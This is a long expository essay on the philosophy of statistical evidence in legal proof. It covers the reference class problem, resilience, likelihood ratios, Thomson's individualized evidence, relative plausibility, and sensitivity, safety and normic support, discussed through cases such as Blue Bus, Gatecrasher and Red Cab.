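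The class of toll collectors is easy to dismiss, because being a courier on that route affects how much heroin someone carries, and once that is known, collecting tolls probably makes no difference. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, and James Franklin would use the class defined by every feature that varies with the outcome in the available data. But a person can belong to several equally narrow classes, and when many features are relevant, the class that combines them may contain only the defendant. Edward Cheng therefore treats the choice of class as a problem of statistical modelling. A class as broad as airline passengers would predict Shonubi's loads badly, while a very narrow one would make the estimate reflect chance patterns in the data.

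These proposals rule out silly classes but still leave several sensible ones. The 117 smugglers were a sensible class, and so were first-time smugglers, for whom nobody had separate figures. Christian Dahlman would also ask whether a class unfairly disadvantages its members. If it does, a court has a reason to avoid the statistic even when it is accurate.

Mike Redmayne replies that all evidence has this problem. A juror who trusts a witness because she gave a detailed description has put her in the class of witnesses who give details, but the witness may also belong to the class of witnesses who were nervous. DNA evidence has the same problem. In *People v. Pizarro* (2003), an FBI analyst testified that about one unrelated Hispanic person in 250,000 would share the defendant's profile. Nobody knew the attacker's race, and a California appeal court objected that the figure for Hispanics was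 irrelevant if the attacker was Asian. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who define probabilities as degrees of belief rather than by frequencies. Outside the courts, it affects the scores that institutions use to predict people's behaviour. Such a score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 30 per cent of the group's members who receive a score of 0.3 go on to do what it predicts. Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that calibration does not guarantee that a score means the same for everyone, since each person belongs to many groups.

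Redmayne is right that the reference class problem affects all evidence, so it cannot distinguish statistics from other evidence. But it may be worse for some kinds of evidence. Lawyers can question a witness about her eyesight and her nerves, and each answer narrows the class a little, whereas examining the Blue Bus company's share of the fleet does not change it. The objection is weakest in Prisoner, where the defendant is chosen at random, so there is no rival class and the probability of 0.99 is hard to dispute.

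### How easily the figure could change

Some writers accept the number but think it is too unstable for a verdict. A probability is resilient if it would stay about the same as further evidence came in. In Prisoner, a single witness who said that the defendant took no part could defeat the case. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not he took part, her testimony lowers the odds of guilt from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and the probability from 0.99 to 0.84. On this view, a verdict should rest on a probability that such evidence would not change much.

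Bayes' rule, however, gives the same result wherever the 0.99 came from. If three witnesses and a fingerprint had produced it, a contrary witness with the same independent accuracy would still bring it down to 0.84. The difference is that the police in such a case have already talked to the people who were there, so a new witness is less likely to appear. This makes resilience hard to separate from the missing-evidence argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that further evidence could nearly always turn up in a real case but cannot in the invented ones. Both arguments fail in the invented cases, because people are no happier to convict on the 0.99 when they learn that it will never change.

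Steele and Colyvan think the doubt is about the probability itself. A figure such as 0.8 comes from a statistical model and is right only if the model is suitable. They call uncertainty about the model "meta-uncertainty". In the real accident in Winthrop, for example, treating the bus as a random draw from the usual traffic ignores the time of day, the possibility that many chartered buses were running that day, and any difference in how safely the companies' drivers drove.

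Their other example is John Puckett, whom California jurors convicted of the 1972 rape and murder of a San Francisco nurse. The police reopened the case three decades later and compared DNA recovered from the victim's body with 338,000 profiles in an offender database. Only Puckett's matched. The jurors heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. They also heard that Puckett had lived in the area and had a 1977 conviction for sexual assault. The match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million if the sample came from the killer and the laboratory made no mistake. If it is as likely as not that the sample came from someone else, the ratio drops by half.

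The possibility of a false match weakens the evidence much more. If a laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting a match, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.1 million to about 10,000, because a mistake would be a far more likely explanation of the match than a coincidence. A rarer profile would hardly raise the ratio.

One objection is that all evidence depends on assumptions like these, so the argument would undermine every verdict. Steele and Colyvan accept that the difference is one of degree, but they give two reasons for thinking that bare statistics are an extreme case. First, a precise number draws attention away from vaguer doubts, whereas everyone knows to ask whether a witness saw well and is telling the truth. Second, if a case rests on one line of evidence, nothing else supports it when that line is wrong. A second laboratory protects against a mistake in the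 first, but not against a bad sample. Testing a second sample helps with that problem, but not with a fault in the science that both tests use.

They argue that a lone eyewitness is also a single line of evidence, so reliance on a single line of evidence does not fully explain why people prefer eyewitness testimony to market-share evidence. They doubt that anyone has established the reasons for that preference well enough to build a theory on it.

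The draft paper *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* shows how much the probability can depend on the model. Getting 0.8 in Blue Bus requires assuming that each of the 100 buses was equally likely to be the one that crashed. Suppose instead that one company, equally likely to be either, has a reckless policy that gives each of its buses a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and that exactly one bus has crashed. If the reckless company is Blue Bus, with 80 buses, the expected number of crashes is four and the probability of exactly one is about 0.07. If it is Red Bus, with 20 buses, the expected number is one and the probability of exactly one is about 0.38. The probability that Blue Bus is responsible is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.38), or 0.16. If the policy carries a 1 per cent risk per bus, the probability is just under 0.7, and if one of the chief executives ordered the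 crash as a murder, it is 0.5.

Most bus accidents are not murders. If ordinary driving causes them and every bus carries the same risk, the probability is again 0.8. The paper grants this, and also that its argument does not change the probability in Prisoner.

Doubt about the model does not always help the defendant. Suppose that a juror gives the 80 per cent model a 70 per cent chance of being apt, and would otherwise have no idea which of the two companies was responsible. Her probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.71, which is still enough for liability. With only two candidates, she would need some reason to suspect the Red Bus company before her probability could fall below one half. *Smith* was different because an unknown number of private and chartered buses were also candidates, so a juror who distrusted the franchise as a guide could reasonably have gone below one half. In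 a criminal case, even a 10 per cent doubt of the same kind as the first juror's could help the defendant, since it would reduce a probability of 0.99 to about 0.94, which is below a threshold of 0.95.

Steele and Colyvan think that in real cases reasonable people's estimates will often fall on both sides of the threshold. A court could then allow either verdict, or it could rule against a defendant only if every reasonable estimate is high enough. They observe that the stricter rule better fits people's misgivings about bare statistics, but they don't choose between the two. A drawback of the stricter rule in civil cases is that it gives the defendant the benefit of every reasonable disagreement, even though the usual argument for a threshold of 0.5 is that mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

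### The likelihood ratio of a headcount

Edward Cheng and Sean Sullivan argue that bare statistics have a likelihood ratio of 1, because a plaintiff could present them against the defendant whatever he had done. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds of liability, so on this view the rodeo organisers have proved nothing about A, even if the probability that he did not pay is 0.501.

Whether the ratio is 1 depends on what the court knew before the count. If A did not pay, all 499 payers are among the other 999 spectators. If he did pay, only 498 of them are. So the likelihood ratio is the probability that 499 of the others paid, divided by the probability that 498 of them did. Suppose that, before the count, the court expected each spectator to pay with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The ratio then works out as

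likelihood ratio = (501 / 499) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

| Probability of paying, before the count (*q*) | Probability that A did not pay, before the count | Likelihood ratio of the count | Probability that A did not pay, after the count |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.499 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.501 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.501 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.501 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.501 |

Spectators do not all decide independently, since friends may climb a fence together. But the ratios stay the same as long as the court has no reason to treat A differently from anyone else.

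The first row gives Cheng and Sullivan's answer, a likelihood ratio of 1, which assumes the court already expected as much gatecrashing as the count revealed. Dahlman, whose own objection to such verdicts is about incentives, argues that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above 1. The lower rows show how that can happen. Most people pay to get into a rodeo, so learning that half of this crowd did not is a good reason to be more suspicious of everyone in it, including A. The effect is much larger in Prisoner. If each prisoner had a 1 in 100 chance of joining an attack, learning that 99 of 100 joined in has a likelihood ratio of 9,801.

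Marcello Di Bello draws a different conclusion from the same kind of variation. He holds that the ratio is, strictly speaking, unknown, because it could take many values depending on the background information. The table supports him about the ratio, but its last column is the same in every row. Someone who does not know what to expect of a rodeo crowd cannot say how much the count added, but can still say that the probability is now 0.501. Steele and Colyvan make the related point that in *Smith* it is unnatural to ask how far the franchise shifted an earlier probability, because the franchise sets the starting probability.

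The likelihood ratio could still solve the puzzle if courts adopted it as the standard of proof and stopped asking how probable liability is. Sullivan favours this approach. One clear advantage is that a court using only the ratio would not need starting probabilities based on demographic information. Such probabilities would make it easier to convict innocent people from some groups than from others on the same evidence. But the court would also lose the protection that base rates give defendants. In the earlier blood-match example, the likelihood ratio was 20, but the probability that the defendant had left the blood was only 0.17.

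## The view that evidence must be explained by what happened

A court that trusts the fleet figures and finds that they pass the threshold may still feel that the plaintiff's case lacks something. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) proposed that it lacks a causal connection between the evidence and the disputed fact. When a witness reports a blue bus, the bus's being blue would explain the report, but it would not explain why one company owns most of the buses in town.

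### Six cabs in ten and 95 pellets in 100

In *Smith v. Red Cab*, one of two cases Thomson invents, Mrs Smith is driving home late at night when a cab weaves toward her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She could see that it was a cab, but not its colour. The town has two cab companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab operated six out of ten of the cabs in town that night. Thomson thinks a rational person should therefore believe to degree 0.6 that Red Cab was responsible, so her argument does not rely on doubts about that figure.

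In *People v. Tice*, Tice and Simonson each want a man called Summers dead. Acting independently, they follow him on a hunting trip and fire at the same time. Tice's shotgun holds 95 pellets and Simonson's holds five. One pellet hits Summers in the head and kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. Prosecutors charge Simonson with attempted murder and Tice with murder, because the probability that Tice fired the fatal pellet is 0.95.

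Tice is a less sympathetic defendant than Red Cab. Even if Simonson's pellet killed Summers, Tice tried to commit murder and failed only by luck, whereas Red Cab did nothing wrong if a green cab caused the accident. Thomson does not think this difference justifies convicting Tice of murder. The law punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, so the prosecution has to prove that he caused the death.

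### Three kinds of causal connection

Thomson suspects that when people ask for "individualized evidence", they want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the defendant's having caused the harm. The connection can take three forms.

| Form | What explains what | Example against Red Cab |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | The disputed fact explains the evidence | A witness says that the cab looked red to him |
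| Forward-looking | The evidence explains the disputed fact | Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl |
| Common cause | Something else explains both | Shortly afterwards, four blocks further on, a red cab hit a parked car, and its driver seemed drunk |

In the last example, the driver's drunkenness would explain both the second crash and Mrs Smith's accident.

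In Thomson's view, the fleet figures fit none of these forms. They would also have been the same if a green cab had caused the accident, and later philosophers developed this point into the idea of sensitivity.

Mrs Smith does have individualized evidence that a cab caused her accident, because the vehicle's being a cab would explain why it looked like one to her. But a cab's colour has nothing to do with whether it looks like a cab. Thomson compares the colour to the cab's having once carried a Presbyterian minister, which might be true but would not help to explain what Mrs Smith saw either.

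Statistics can have the required explanatory connection to what happened. Suppose a man claims an organisation refused him a job because of his race, and shows that the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. If the organisation intends to discriminate, that intention would explain both the make-up of its workforce and its refusal to hire him, so the figures are individualized evidence of the common-cause kind. A survey showing that 60 per cent of local employers discriminate would be more like the fleet figures, since this employer's intentions would explain almost nothing about the survey result. The workforce figures may still be weak evidence about one applicant, because an organisation that discriminates may have rejected him for lacking a qualification rather than for his race.

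Conversely, evidence without numbers can lack the connection. Thomson points out that the evidence in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* was not statistical at all.

A frequency can also help make a witness's testimony individualized. In another of Thomson's examples, a witness sees a man commit a killing and describes him as one-legged, left-handed, entirely bald and extremely tall. The defendant, Mullins, fits the description. Suppose one man in ten million fits it and the world contains a billion men. Then about 100 men fit it, and the probability that Mullins is the killer is only 0.01. Nothing the witness saw distinguishes him from the other 99. But suppose the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, as Mullins does, and only one man in 100 billion could be expected to have all five features. Mullins is then almost certainly the only match, and Thomson counts the testimony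 as individualized evidence against him.

This example would let her accept a conviction based on a sufficiently rare DNA match. It also makes individualized evidence a matter of degree, because the jury's confidence that no other man matches depends on a frequency.

### Luck and guarantees

Red Cab is already more likely than not to be responsible, so the causal connection isn't needed to reach a probability of 0.5. Thomson also accepts that a witness may be less reliable than a good statistic. She thinks individualized evidence provides something other than a higher probability, which she explains by comparing verdicts with claims to knowledge.

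Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and he correctly concludes that Bert will lose. The probability was 0.95, but Alfred did not know that Bert would lose, and he would not have known it however many tickets the organisers had sold. In another lottery, the winner is drawn from the ticket stubs. Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket before the draw. If Alice is right about the stub, it is much more plausible that she knew Bertha would lose. The torn stub guaranteed that Bertha would lose, whereas it was "just luck" that Alfred's belief was true.

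Someone who says "I know" invites other people to rely on him. If Alfred tells Bert to throw away Bert's tickets because he knows they will lose, Bert can complain that Alfred had no inside information, and his complaint is equally strong whether the tickets win or lose. The more a listener stands to lose by relying on a false claim, the surer the speaker should be that he has a guarantee.

Jurors do not say that they know the defendant is guilty, but their verdict leads directly to a penalty. If they reached it by tossing a coin, they would treat him unjustly even if he happened to be guilty. Jurors who convicted Tice on the pellet count would have a much better reason than a coin toss, but Thomson thinks it would still be only luck if their verdict were true. She has considerable sympathy for the view that such a verdict is unjust, even if Tice did fire the fatal pellet and deserves the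 punishment.

Her account keeps the two standards of proof. In a criminal case, jurors must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the facts available to them guarantee guilt. In a civil case, they must think it more probable than not that the facts guarantee liability. She can therefore accept that all evidence ultimately rests on statistics. For example, the more often green cabs look red to a witness, the less confident a jury should be that a red cab caused what he saw.

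Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replied to Thomson in the same journal issue. He describes a witness who thinks the cab was red but is unsure because the night was stormy and the lamps distort colours. He doubts that a correct verdict based on this testimony would depend any less on luck than one based on the fleet figures. Thomson can answer that the verdict would not be lucky if the cab's being red caused the witness's impression. But the jury has to judge how likely that is, and her test can then reject witnesses whom courts would accept.

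Suppose that the two companies run equal numbers of cabs, and that the earlier passer-by, who names the right colour 70 per cent of the time, sees it clearly on 40 per cent of occasions and guesses on the rest. He is right every time he sees clearly and half the time he guesses, which makes 70 per cent overall. If he says "red", the probability that the cab was red is 0.7, but the probability that he says so because he saw its colour is only 0.4, so Thomson's civil standard would exclude a verdict based on his word. If he never guessed, but the street lights misled him 30 per cent of the time, both probabilities would be 0.7 and the verdict could stand. Jurors will rarely know which kind of witness they have, and it is hard to see why the cab company should care about the difference, since its risk of paying for someone else's accident is 30 per cent either way.

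Schmalbeck also objects that jurors need only find liability sufficiently probable and don't have to know anything. This weakens the comparison with Alfred, who wrongs Bert partly by pretending to have better information than he does. A civil verdict means only that liability is more likely than not, so it doesn't mislead anyone about its grounds. Thomson could reply that the court does more than state a probability, because it makes Red Cab pay in full. Against that, Schmalbeck makes the probabilist's point from Blue Bus that dismissing the claim would be about as unjust to the plaintiff as full liability would be to the defendant.

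### Whether the size of a fleet is a cause

Schmalbeck first tries to show that the fleet figures meet Thomson's own definition. He argues that the vehicle looked like a cab to Mrs Smith because it was a cab, and therefore 60 per cent likely to belong to Red Cab. This fails because, as Thomson's remark about the minister shows, the fact that it was a cab explains how it looked without the 60 per cent likelihood.

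His second attempt is more successful. He argues that if a drunken party can explain why a red cab caused the accident, so can the fact that Red Cab operated most of the cabs. The party matters because it makes a red cab more likely to be the one driving erratically, and a larger fleet has the same effect. If a company puts an extra cab on the road and that cab crashes, the company has helped to cause the accident. Thomson would need to explain why that connection is not "appropriate", a term she never fully defines.

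He then supposes that Green Cab gave the party. He thinks a court would want to know how many drunk drivers each company had on the road, and both the party and the fleet sizes help to answer that. Suppose that only drunk drivers cause such accidents, that 5 per cent of each company's drivers are normally drunk, and that the party doubles Green Cab's rate. With 60 red cabs and 40 green ones, Red Cab has three drunk drivers and Green Cab has four, so Green Cab is probably responsible. With 80 red cabs and 20 green ones, Red Cab has four and Green Cab has two, so Red Cab is probably responsible, even though the party is individualized evidence against Green Cab. Thomson would presumably hold neither company liable in the second case. Schmalbeck sees no reason to give either piece of evidence a higher status than the other.

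*People v. Tice* creates a similar difficulty. If one of Tice's pellets killed Summers, Tice's firing 95 pellets at him would explain why, at least as directly as a party would explain an accident. The shooting therefore looks like forward-looking individualized evidence, yet Thomson offers the case as one that lacks such evidence. She could reply that Simonson fired too, but the party would count as individualized evidence against Red Cab even if some of Green Cab's drivers had also been drinking.

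Schmalbeck concludes that he cannot distinguish individualized evidence from relevant evidence. This conclusion goes too far, because Thomson's backward-looking examples differ from the fleet figures. His criticism is strongest against her forward-looking examples.

He attributes the unease about Red Cab to doubts about its share of the cabs, much like those about the Blue Bus company's share. If Red Cab was changing shifts at the time and had only half its cabs on the road, while Green Cab had 80 per cent of its out, Red Cab's share would fall to about 48 per cent. In Tice's case, a shot of 95 pellets would probably have caused several wounds, so a single wound may point to Simonson. Thomson could change her examples to remove both doubts.

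In the most troubling statistical case Schmalbeck could devise, 60 per cent of taxpayers in an income bracket overstate their charitable donations by at least $500, and the tax authority charges everyone in the bracket accordingly. Even this seemed permissible to him, because an honest taxpayer could produce records. His argument depends on people having evidence about themselves, which the spectator at the rodeo did not have.

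### The more plausible story

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo also connect proof with explanation, but they compare explanations of the evidence as a whole. Under their theory of relative plausibility, jurors in a civil case find for the side whose account of events is more plausible. In a criminal case, the prosecution needs a plausible story of guilt, and the defendant is in serious danger of conviction if he has no plausible alternative. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein list qualities that make a story convincing, such as coherence, simplicity, coverage of the evidence and a clear account of causes, but there is no formula for combining them.

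Allen and Stein think that comparing the parties' stories avoids a problem with probability thresholds. Suppose that a plaintiff must prove that she had a contract with the defendant and that he broke it. If each claim has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the probability of both is 0.49. She would lose if the court required a probability above 0.5 for the whole case, although each claim meets that threshold separately. If the court compares her story with the defendant's instead, she can win.

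Relative plausibility also resembles what psychologists have found about jurors. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to reach individual verdicts. In their story model, a juror arranges the evidence into a story, then chooses the verdict category that fits it best. Jurors have to arrange the evidence because witnesses and exhibits present the events in a jumbled order (Hastie and Pennington 1996). According to the Open University's *Jury decision making*, the story model is the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide. Allen and Stein also cite a study of deliberations in 50 civil cases, in which jurors built and compared accounts of what had happened.

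Judges have noticed the same tendency. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man accused of possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit his earlier conviction so that jurors would not hear its details. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted his offer. But it added that, because "a syllogism is not a story", prosecutors may normally present their evidence in full.

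This research supports relative plausibility less than it seems to. In *Thin empirics*, Simon (2019) tends to agree with Allen and Pardo's conclusion but complains that they offer no testable hypotheses or data. He denies that the story model can make up for this. The model also describes how jurors think, which does not settle how they should think.

It is unclear who should win Red Cab under this theory. Allen and Stein hold that fact-finders rely on the details of the particular event rather than the frequencies of similar events, even when those are available, which suggests that Mrs Smith should lose. But Allen (1991) argued that the more plausible story should win, however implausible it is and whatever kind of evidence supports it. He called the supposed division between statistical and non-statistical evidence "essentially false". Mrs Smith's story is that a red cab caused her accident,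 and the company's is that a green cab did. Both explain her testimony equally well, and the only reason to prefer hers is that more of the cabs were red. On Allen's earlier view, she should apparently win.

Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, raises the same problem with a version of Gatecrasher in which 999 of 1,000 spectators did not pay. One response is that a headcount is not a story about any particular spectator. Urbaniak thinks a stubborn opponent could answer that "he did not pay" is a story, and a more plausible one than "he paid". Di Bello would require the prosecution to answer natural questions about what happened, such as how the attack in the prison yard began and what each prisoner did. But a philosopher can stipulate that no answers exist, just as one can stipulate that evidence is missing. Urbaniak,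 for example, imagines that an accident at a nuclear plant has destroyed all the electronics in the area, including any cameras.

Urbaniak's own solution is that a prosecutor who claims that one spectator is guilty must also accept any relevant claim that is at least as likely. The other 999 spectators are just as likely to be guilty, so the prosecutor has to accuse everyone, which contradicts the agreed fact that one person paid. If the prosecutor accuses only one spectator, the story has an unexplained gap. Urbaniak's formal rule needs some repair because it compares probabilities after assuming the prosecution's story. On that assumption, the accused spectator is certainly guilty, while each of the others has only a 998 in 999 chance of being guilty. The argument works if the comparison uses the evidence alone. Even then, it does not protect Red Cab. The probability that Green Cab was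 responsible is only 0.4, so Mrs Smith can blame Red Cab without also having to blame Green Cab.

### Whether plausibility is a kind of probability

Relative plausibility may not be a rival to legal probabilism if comparing stories means comparing probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Gelbach (2019) argued in *It's all relative* that the theory is consistent with the leading probabilistic accounts of evidence. Wittlin described it in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* as probabilism under the constraints of a typical trial.

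Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, a preprint from April, argues that the debate between the two views confuses two levels of analysis. The distinction comes from David Marr's work on vision. A computational description states what task a system performs, and an algorithmic description states how. For example, a system that turns 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 into 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 is sorting numbers, and it could use any of several procedures. Showing that one procedure is inefficient does not challenge the claim that the system sorts. In Lazic's view, relative plausibility describes the jury's task, which is to compare explanations, while probability theory provides a method of doing it consistently.

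A result that Richard Cox published in 1946 links plausibility to probability. Suppose that numbers represent how plausible each claim is, and that they meet some conditions of consistency, such as not depending on the order in which the evidence arrives. Cox showed that such numbers can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two stories is then their posterior odds. Lazic adds that jurors may assess the evidence as a whole, because probability theory does not require them to take it item by item.

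His answer to the contract problem is less convincing. He multiplies the odds on the two claims, 0.7/0.3 in each case, and gets about 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. But this compares the probability that both claims are true, 0.49, with the probability that both are false, 0.09. It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one claim is true, in which case the plaintiff should lose. The odds that both claims are true are only 0.49 to 0.51. Allen and Stein had already criticised a comparative method of Cheng's for suppressing the probabilities of opposing scenarios.

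Lazic also suggests allowing for gaps in the evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This would help Tice but not Red Cab. If jurors start with even odds and treat the fleet sizes as evidence, the ratio against Red Cab is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A power of 0.5 reduces it to about 1.2, and no power above 0 reduces it to 1, so Mrs Smith still wins. The same power of 0.5 reduces the ratio against Tice from 19 to about 4.4, which gives a probability of 0.81, too low for a murder conviction. Combining the two theories in this way therefore explains the intuition about the criminal case more easily than the one about the civil case.

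In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo (2023) responded to an earlier attempt to equate plausibility with posterior odds. They disputed its foundations, but also argued that their theory could stand even if their critics were right about everything, because it is meant to explain much more than the final judgement, including how judges and juries interact.

Lazic's argument also depends on whether judgements about stories meet Cox's conditions. Jurors may find "a Red Cab driver who had been drinking at the company's party hit her" a better explanation than "a red cab hit her". But the detailed story cannot be more probable, because whenever it is true, the shorter one is too. Lazic would have to treat a higher rating for the detailed story as an error. Someone who thinks proof requires an explanation could reply that Mrs Smith's case lacks exactly this kind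 of detail.

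## The view that proof requires knowledge or something close to it

Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets can be almost certain after the draw that it has lost, but most people would not say she knows this until she sees the result. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) compares her with a woman who had a one in a thousand chance of winning, then looks up the winning numbers in a newspaper and does not find her own. If the newspaper would miss a winning number about once in a thousand times, the chance that this woman won is also about one in a million. Yet she seems to know that she has lost, and it is hard to deny this without denying that people can learn anything from newspapers.

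Both women have the same chance of having won, so a difference in probability cannot separate them. Several philosophers think a court with only the fleet figures is in the first woman's position. Thomson used lotteries to argue for a causal connection between the evidence and the disputed fact. Later writers have mostly abandoned causal theories of knowledge and proposed other ways to distinguish knowledge from a very good bet.

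Prisoner has the same structure as a lottery. The 100 prisoners are the tickets, and the one who took no part is the winning ticket. The charge that the defendant is guilty corresponds to the claim that a particular ticket lost, and each has a probability of 0.99. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes one prisoner from another, so a court that could conclude that this one was guilty could conclude the same about all 100, although it knows that one is innocent. Gatecrasher also has this structure, but with a much lower probability of guilt, since nearly half the tickets are winners. Enoch and colleagues use a version in which only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid, so the probability is again 0.99. Blue Bus also leaves the court with only the odds to go on, but it is less like a lottery because there was only one accident, and a verdict against the company contradicts nothing that the court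 knows.

Enoch and colleagues think the special features of courts cannot fully explain why people hesitate about verdicts, because people hesitate in the same way about lottery tickets, where there is no trial and nobody to punish.

Requiring courts to know that the defendant did it would be too strict. Nobody can know something false, but as Ross points out, a court that believes several convincing witnesses who all turn out to be mistaken has arguably made the right decision on its evidence. Most proposals therefore require something that usually accompanies knowledge.

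### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. The first ticket holder's belief is not sensitive. If her ticket had won, the odds against it would still have been a million to one, and she would still have believed it had lost. The newspaper reader's belief is sensitive, because if her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her number.

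In Blue Bus, if a red bus had hit Mrs Brown, the Blue Bus company would still own 80 per cent of the buses, and a court that relied on that figure would still have held the company liable. The result is different if the court relies on a passer-by who names the right colour 70 per cent of the time and says that the bus was blue. If the bus had been red, he would probably have said so, and the court would not have found against the company. The words "most probably" allow for the 30 per cent of the time when he is wrong.

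The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that testimony can be a proper basis for a verdict without being sensitive. Suppose that the bus was red and the witness lied and said it was blue to damage the Blue Bus company. His testimony is not sensitive because, like any evidence for a false claim, it exists even though the claim is false. But if nobody gave the court a reason to doubt him, it acted properly in believing him. The same is true if he did see a blue bus but had a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever he saw.

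Smith's other counterexample is a statistical case that passes the test. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till record shows that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe with one of the televisions and know nothing else about him. Suppose Joe is an opportunistic thief who joined in only when he saw other people looting. If he had not stolen a television, he would have gone home without one, and no court would have convicted him. The evidence is therefore sensitive to his guilt, but it still seems wrong to convict him on the basis that 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen.

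Gatecrasher has the same weakness. Enoch and colleagues assume that the spectator would have bought a ticket and sat in the same seat if he had not climbed the fence. If he would have gone home instead, the headcount is sensitive to his guilt. It is hard to see why what he would have done otherwise should affect whether the headcount proves anything.

Enoch and colleagues had anticipated the lying witness. They replied that bad testimony can be insensitive, but even good statistical evidence is insensitive. Joe's case is a problem for the claim about statistical evidence. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, maintain that their account can deal with the counterexamples. Ross mentions another defence, that courts should avoid all statistical evidence because doing so makes sensitive verdicts more common. This rule would give the right answer in both of Smith's examples,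 since it would admit the liar's testimony and block Joe's conviction. But sensitivity was supposed to distinguish statistical evidence from other evidence, and a court applying this rule would need another way to do so.

Smith also thinks a court could not use the test. The evidence may be sensitive to Joe's guilt if he stole his television, but it is not if he is the one customer who paid, so the court would have to decide whether Joe was guilty before it could tell whether the evidence was good enough to convict him. Pardo (2025), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, suggests asking instead whether the evidence would be sensitive if the claim were true. A court could answer that question, but if it supposes that Joe is an opportunistic thief, the evidence counts as sensitive.

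### Safety

Duncan Pritchard has argued that what matters is how easily a verdict could have been wrong. A belief is safe if it is true and would still be true if things were slightly different. Safety differs from probability because an improbable event may need only a small change to bring it about. A losing lottery ticket would have won if a few numbered balls had fallen differently. In Blue Bus, the verdict would have been wrong if a red bus had been on the street at that moment. More would have to go wrong for a careful witness to be mistaken.

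Pardo gives the example of a witness who picks out the right man from a photograph, but who would have picked out any photograph the police showed him. The identification is correct but worth very little, because it could easily have been wrong. Pardo thinks that safety is a better guide than sensitivity to the value of evidence. Suppose another witness would have wrongly identified the suspect only if the real criminal had worn an elaborate disguise to look like him. If the suspect had been innocent, the criminal would have worn that disguise, and the witness would still have identified the suspect. Her identification is therefore insensitive, but it is still strong evidence if this could not easily have happened.

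It is less clear that safety separates the passer-by's testimony from the fleet figures. He is wrong about three buses in ten, and only two in ten are red, so a mistake by him does not seem a more remote possibility than the bus being red. Pritchard's supporters could answer that the passer-by's errors are not spread evenly. If he makes them at dusk or from a distance, he could not easily be wrong on a bright day at close range, which is a good reason to ask him about the light. But if he errs three times in ten in all conditions, a safety requirement would seem to exclude his testimony along with the fleet figures.

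False verdicts are a problem here too. Philosophers usually count the actual situation as the nearest one, so a false verdict is never safe, however good the evidence for it.

Pardo avoids this difficulty by claiming less. He treats safety as one of several things that affect how much a piece of evidence is worth. He doesn't require verdicts to be safe, and he accepts that courts properly admit some unsafe evidence. Enoch and Spectre complained that he had not shown why safety should matter in court. He answers that the parties to a trial are arguing about which of a few possibilities is the real one, so it matters whether the evidence is reliable across those possibilities. That is plausible, but his more modest claim no longer solves the puzzle, because a juror who gives the fleet figures somewhat less weight for being unsafe may still think it more likely than not that the bus was blue.

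### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith's own proposal begins with an example from Roderick Chisholm. A man sees what looks like a sheep in a meadow and concludes that there is a sheep there. He is actually looking at a disguised dog, but a real sheep is grazing elsewhere in the meadow, hidden behind a hill. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he does not know that there is a sheep in the meadow. He lacks this knowledge because of his unusual surroundings, not because of a fault in his evidence. Smith compares him with the holder of a losing lottery ticket. She expected her ticket to lose, and it did, but she did not know that it would. The draw was fair and nothing unusual happened, so Smith concludes that the fault lies in her evidence.

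He calls the missing element normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would require more explanation than its being true. If the animal that looks like a sheep is not one, something must explain it, such as a disguise or a trick of the light. If the ticket wins, no explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win.

The two versions of Blue Bus differ in the same way. If a witness says that the bus was blue when it was red, there must be some explanation for the false testimony. The witness may have been lying or hallucinating, or a rival's bus may have been carrying the Blue Bus logo. If the evidence is instead that the company owns 80 per cent of the buses, and the bus was red, it may simply have been one of the other 20 per cent. Raising the share to 99 per cent would make that more surprising, but it still would not require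 an explanation.

This condition handles both of Smith's examples against sensitivity. The lying witness's testimony provides normic support, and the evidence against Joe provides none. A court can also apply the condition without first deciding who is guilty. Smith offers it as a necessary condition on the evidence as a whole, and it can be combined with a probability threshold. He sees a reason to keep the threshold, because so many things can interfere with an eyewitness's memory that a mistake may be quite likely, even though any particular mistake would have an explanation. Further evidence can remove normic support, as when a second witness denies that the bus was blue.

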